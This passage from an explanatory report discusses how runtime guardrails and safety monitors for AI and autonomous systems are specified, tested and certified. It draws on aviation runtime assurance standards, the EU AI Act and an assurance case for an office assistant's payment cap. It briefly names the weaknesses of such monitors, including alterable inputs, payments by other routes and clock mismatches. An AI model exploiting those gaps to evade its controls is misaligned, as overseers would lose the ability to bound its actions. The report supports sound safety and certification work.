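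Ray proposes a minimum standard for studies of runtime guardrails, which covers the rule, the error rates, the effects of blocking and the basis of any guarantee. Singh and colleagues add a useful principle for weighing such evidence, which is that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary support. Precise timing measurements, for example, cannot make up for a missing test of the fallback. Taken together with the problems described above, these proposals suggest that a study should state:

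- the exact rule, and who or what decides whether a term such as "confidential" applies;
- what the mechanism observes, and which of those data the monitored system or an attacker can alter;
- what it can change, at what moment, and what happens if it crashes or answers too late;
- which models, sensors or data it shares with the monitored system;
- the threshold used, with both the miss rate and the false-block rate at that threshold;
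- the unit of each rate, such as an action, a task or a session, and how the researchers labelled the cases;
- the number of violating and compliant cases, the uncertainty that follows from it, and how common violations are in ordinary use;
- whether the mechanism met its target only by blocking everything;
- the results of matched runs with and without the mechanism, including tasks completed, violations prevented and new violations that appeared;
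- whether the monitored system can tell that something has blocked it, and how much results vary when nothing changes;
- what attackers in the tests knew and could alter;
- the time and computing power that each check needs;
- the assumptions behind any guarantee, and the conditions under which it no longer holds.

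## What the names mean for certification

Certification, as Hobbs and colleagues define it, determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for similar systems. A certifier who reads that a car "has a safety monitor" cannot yet check anything. The developer also has to supply:

- a function, such as "brake fully when the distance to a stationary obstacle falls to the stopping distance";
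- a claim about risk, such as "on dry roads, this prevents at least 99 per cent of the collisions with walls that the driving software would otherwise cause";
- evidence for the claim, such as brake tests, a proof of the switching rule and trials with faulty sensors;
- an assurance level for each part, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it.

Tests alone could support the 99 per cent claim with 95 per cent confidence if the brake worked in all of 299 representative trials. Such tests are impractical for the strictest aviation claims. According to Hobbs and colleagues, "extremely improbable" in commercial aviation means a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one event in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

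Aviation authorities therefore also look at how developers work. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* explains that civil aviation uses development assurance levels from A to E, with level A requiring the most rigorous process.

### Warning, blocking and falling back

Brat and Pai give several aviation examples of runtime assurance or something close to it. Auto GCAS takes control of a diving aircraft. Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring compares redundant GPS measurements and alerts the user to a faulty signal. Engine health monitoring checks for early signs of a fault. A certifier could credit Auto GCAS with preventing a crash. The other two provide information, so any reduction in risk depends on what a pilot, a mechanic or another system does with it.

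ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) defines runtime assurance more narrowly, as a method of ensuring that a system's behaviour remains in a safe state. It requires a recovery function as well as a monitor, so a monitor that only sounds a buzzer can be runtime assurance in NASA's memorandum but not under F3269. An applicant who used NASA's definition but applied for approval under F3269 could be missing the required recovery function.

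The standard allows a human to act as the recovery function, so a buzzer and a pilot together might qualify. But a recovery function has to be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. In its example of ground collision avoidance, ASTM treats the pilot as the unassured part, because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. An applicant who relied on a pilot's response would have to show that the pilot could respond in time.

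Blocking an action does not guarantee a safe fallback. If a car is rolling towards a wall and a monitor blocks the driving software's commands without sending others in their place, the car keeps rolling towards the wall.

A method with "safety" in its name and a mathematical proof behind it may still guarantee less than it seems to. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* discusses "safety post-processing", a method from the car industry for vision software that draws boxes around the objects it detects. The method enlarges each box enough to guarantee that it contains the whole object. The guarantee doesn't cover a wall that the software fails to detect, because the method has no box to enlarge.

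### How ASTM F3269 limits an untrusted function

The standard's first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It is meant for a "complex function", which is any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. A learned autopilot is one example.

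Designers set predefined bounds, which the system must never cross, and a trigger threshold, the earlier point at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. Suppose the example car must stay at least one metre from the wall. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay, it needs 35 metres to stop, so the threshold must be at least 36 metres from the wall. Between the two limits, the car is in the "recovery region". It may stop there safely, or leave the region and return to the control of its driving software. If it comes within a metre of the wall, the runtime assurance has failed, even if there is no collision.

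The standard also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the conditions in which each recovery function is assured to keep the system safe, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on those in which each monitor is assured to detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

A condition counts toward the system's coverage only if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function cover it. Suppose engineers have assured a car's monitor in clear weather and fog, and its brakes on dry and wet roads. Adding a second monitor that works in snowfall would extend the coverage to snowfall on those roads. Extra monitors would not extend it to ice, because no recovery function works on ice. The designer must ensure that the system operates only within the calculated coverage.

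Other requirements cover faults that the word "monitor" does not suggest. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and detect failures in the protective parts. They should also define an acceptable false-alarm rate.

To comply, designers derive requirements from the standard, write them into the specification of the aircraft or other larger system, and verify them there. A certifier therefore cannot tell from the phrase "complies with F3269" which bounds or conditions apply. Compliance is also not the same as approval. An employee of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, helped Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the revision, but according to the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft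 with complex functions.

### What NASA recommends

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations to inform the FAA and industry standards bodies. They call the recommendations preliminary and incomplete, so an applicant cannot treat them as rules. The recommendations are still a useful test of whether a mechanism deserves a certifier's trust.

The mechanism should be simpler to specify and validate than the system it monitors. A distance check meets this criterion, but a guardian agent built on a language model similar to the assistant's probably would not.

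The monitor should be as independent of the monitored system as possible. More strictly, Brat and Pai require that conditions that make the monitored system fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback. For example, if a power failure could shut down the driving software, the emergency brake would need its own power supply.

A runtime enforcement mechanism's assurance level should match the severity of the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and can never be lower than that of the monitored system. How often it acts makes no difference. An emergency brake that acts once in ten years still needs the highest level if a failure on that occasion could kill someone.

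The fallback must work correctly and safely when invoked from any viable state in which the monitor might use it. Showing this is much harder than testing the fallback by itself. Full braking may be safe on a straight road but make the car skid if it is already swerving. For the office assistant, engineers would have to check what happens if access ends before the deposit, after it, or while the bank is processing the balance.

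Brat and Pai also want developers to include dangers that the mechanism itself creates in the safety analysis. If an emergency brake stops a car for steam, the car behind may hit it. Developers should be able to trace each requirement to the monitor's code and each part of the code back to a requirement, which would reveal both missing checks and functions that no requirement calls for.

### How much assurance the monitored system still needs

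In certification, "credit" means that developers may provide less assurance for one part because another part protects against its failures. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. They argue that with it, engineers no longer need to design the main controller to traditional safety standards, which may not suit it. Brat and Pai state that runtime assurance "does not replace or eliminate" the duty to assure the monitored system. They reason that a certifier has to judge the whole system, and that assuring the untrusted part adds a defence against unforeseen dangerous interactions.

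The two positions are closer than these statements suggest. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller, and Brat and Pai do not ask for equal assurance of every part. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, which Pai also co-wrote, describes what current aviation processes would allow. If the monitor, switch and fallback reach level A, the AI function may drop to level C, but no lower. Designers can take this credit only once, so if they have already lowered the requirement at the level of the whole aircraft, they cannot lower it again inside one of its systems.

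The paper adds two conditions. The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the AI function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Isolating the monitor from the AI function might satisfy the second condition. The paper expresses doubt that developers can meet the first, or bring an AI function up to level C at all.

ASTM's standard calls runtime assurance an "alternative" to assurance during design, although its introduction also mentions combining the two. It warns that designers should not use runtime assurance as a substitute for poor design of the complex function. Brat and Pai consider this consistent with their own position, because assurance objectives are needed to determine whether a design is poor. Their argument is sensible, but the standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for best practice, so its warning is a recommendation,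 whereas Brat and Pai describe a continuing obligation.

The conflict matters in practice when the records needed for assurance are missing. Suppose a drone maker buys vision software from a car supplier that will not release the source code. F3269 lists car components and products without available source code among the things that runtime assurance makes usable. Under NASA's recommendation, the drone maker would still have to assure the software and might have no way to do so.

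F3269 aims to let developers upgrade a complex function after certification, for example by retraining it, with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the monitor detects every dangerous action and the fallback always works. Otherwise, software that is safer by itself can make the monitored car less safe, as Terrosi and colleagues showed in a driving simulation. Their result supports Brat and Pai on this point.

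The dispute therefore depends largely on how complete the monitor's detection is. Keeping a drone inside a fixed area needs only an accurate position and a reliable way to turn or land, so a certifier could reasonably give the monitor much of the credit. There is no similarly simple way to check that every obstacle in a camera image has been recognised. Brat and Pai warn that machine learning leaves assurance problems that a runtime mechanism does not solve.

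### Aviation standards for machine learning

Conventional processes provide no accepted way to assure a learned function to level C. A joint committee of SAE International, which writes standards for aircraft and vehicles, and the European body EUROCAE has worked on the problem since 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlines what a standard for machine learning in safety-critical aviation would need. The second, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), sets out a taxonomy and states that it is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The taxonomy may help applicants and certifiers understand each other, but it sets no requirements for applicants to meet.

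The guidelines that developers could follow are in a separate document, ED-324/ARP6983. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), dated August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. A EUROCAE list stored two months earlier described the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026. Both dates are only targets, so applicants need to check whether the document has been published before relying on it.

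*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* noted in 2023 that the joint committee and EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, had outlined possible objectives for the development process. It found little guidance on how to arrange monitors, fallbacks and learned parts into a safe design.

### Terms in road, industrial and EU rules

Outside aviation, the main standards and the EU AI Act use further terms, which differ in what they commit a developer to:

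| Text | Term | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general | Safety function | Reaching or keeping a safe state in a particular hazardous event, with a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 |
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Safety mechanism | Detecting or controlling faults so that the vehicle keeps working or reaches a safe state, with levels from A to D |
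| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Safety-related function, with or without AI | Descriptions of risks and methods, but no requirements, because it is a technical report |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the whole product is safe |
| EU AI Act | Safety component | A legal category that can make an AI system high-risk |

The levels are not interchangeable between standards. The strictest level is 4 in IEC 61508 and D in ISO 26262, but in aviation D is close to the bottom of the scale. A supplier who advertised a "level D monitor" would be making almost opposite claims to a car maker and an aircraft maker.

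IEC 61508 comes closest to the claim about risk that a certifier needs. For a safety function needed less than once a year, safety integrity level 2 means that the function fails, on average, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. The term "safety monitor" does not by itself imply any particular probability of failure.

ISO 26262 can give a monitor more credit than the aviation practice described above. It lets developers divide a requirement at the strictest level, D, between two sufficiently independent parts, so the monitor can carry level D while the driving software needs only ordinary quality management. However, the standard deals with malfunctions, and a vision network that fails to detect a wall may be running as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings.

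Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's defence laboratory, cite UL 4600 as part of a trend in which standards for new technologies set high-level objectives and leave developers to show how they meet them. This approach suits mechanisms with unfamiliar names, because the developer has to explain what each one contributes.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines "safety component" broadly, to include any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Learned software that controls an industrial machine can therefore be a safety component even though its purpose is production. A conventional program that stops the machine fulfils a safety function but is not an AI system, so it would not be a high-risk AI system in its own right. Cars and civil aircraft remain mostly under their own approval laws.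 The office assistant's payment cap would probably not be a safety component, since its failure would cost money but not endanger anyone.

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

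### From "has a guardrail" to a claim that can be checked

No comparable certification scheme tells an office whether its assistant's guardrail is good enough. General AI standards exist, but Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls at runtime. He separates four things that the word "guardrail" tends to merge. For the office assistant, they might be:

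- a governance objective: the assistant spends only what the office has authorised;
- technical controls: a restricted bank account, a payment gate and a log;
- a runtime guardrail: the gate, which is the only one of these controls that intervenes in a proposed payment;
- assurance evidence: records and test results that show whether the gate exists, ran and worked.

Koch then writes each control as a tuple, ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩, whose seven entries a reviewer can inspect one by one. His own example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. Applied to the assistant's cap, the tuple could read:

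| Entry | Payment cap |
|---|---|
| Who acts (*a*) | The assistant, or any agent it calls |
| Type of action (*x*) | Placing a payment order |
| What the rule protects (*r*) | The office's bank account |
| Condition (φ) | Paid today + uncancellable orders due today + this payment ≤ €1,000 |
| Decision (δ) | Allow if the condition holds; otherwise, or if the total is unknown, deny |
| Evidence (ε) | A signed record of the amount, the previous total, the decision and the bank's response |
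| Owner (*o*) | The head of finance |

Before assigning a control to runtime, Koch asks whether the harm must be prevented in advance, whether the necessary facts are visible by then, and whether the rule is precise. The payment cap passes all these tests, as does the rule in his purchasing example that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" does not pass, because fairness takes judgement, so he assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review. A vendor who claimed to enforce fairness with a guardrail would probably be enforcing some narrower rule.

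The table leads to a claim that somebody can check: "On any calendar day in Paris, payments that the assistant orders from the office account never total more than €1,000." An assurance case sets out why anyone should believe it. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for monitors, with separate claims about the monitored component, the guard that detects a problem and the recovery action. A further "side claim" has to justify why these are enough when taken together. For the cap, the claims and evidence could be:

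1. Every payment order passes through the gate. Evidence: an inventory of the assistant's accounts and cards, and attempts to pay by other routes.
2. The gate calculates the total correctly. Evidence: a proof or tests, including payments proposed at the same moment.
3. A denial stops the payment, even if the gate has crashed. Evidence: tests in which engineers shut the gate down.
4. A denial leaves the office in an acceptable position. Evidence: trials with half-finished bookings, and a person who can complete them.

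The first three support the cap itself, and the fourth supports the wider claim that the office can safely use it. A vendor could easily leave out the fourth because the cap holds without it.

Bloomfield and colleagues also have reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. One defeater for the second claim is that the gate may use a different clock. If the gate resets at midnight in London, which is 01:00 in Paris, the assistant could pay €1,000 at 00:30 Paris time and another €1,000 at 03:00. The gate would count the payments on different days, although they would total €2,000 on the same day in Paris. The developer could change the clock or the wording of the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for monitors too, including guards that respond too slowly, guards so sensitive that they make the wider system unsafe, and monitors that become outdated as the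 learned component changes.

Signed records alone do not complete the case for certification. Koch notes that proving a guardrail ran is different from proving it made the system safe. If the gate used the wrong clock, its log would accurately record two decisions that looked correct.

For the privacy rule, "has a guardrail" has to become a statistical claim, such as "the filter misses fewer than 5 per cent of emails that reveal salary or customer data". Supporting this claim with 95 per cent confidence would require the filter to catch all of 59 independent test leaks, or at least 92 of 93. The tests would also have to resemble the leaks that occur in use. Bloomfield and colleagues give similarly specific examples for vision systems, such as a tracker that identifies 80 per cent of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. They acknowledge that it is difficult to relate benchmark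 scores to failures in operation.

Koch does not test his method, so his paper does not show that organisations using it have safer agents. He also bases his account of the standards on public summaries. The tuple is still useful as a checklist, because a control cannot be certified until the vendor can specify its condition, decision and owner.

### Which harms are documented

The inconsistency in terminology is well documented. Hobbs and colleagues list aliases, and NASA's memorandum and F3269 define runtime assurance differently.

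A misunderstood name could plausibly lead an applicant to leave out a recovery function, a buyer to mistake a mechanism that only raises an alarm for one that can stop the system, or a certifier to accept weaker evidence for a learned controller because of a monitor that cannot stop it. These consequences are inferred from the definitions. Neither Brat and Pai nor Hobbs and colleagues trace an accident or a failed application to a misunderstood name. Certification authorities are better placed to find out whether such misunderstandings matter, because they could record how often they have to ask applicants what a named mechanism does and how often the answer changes the assurance level they require.
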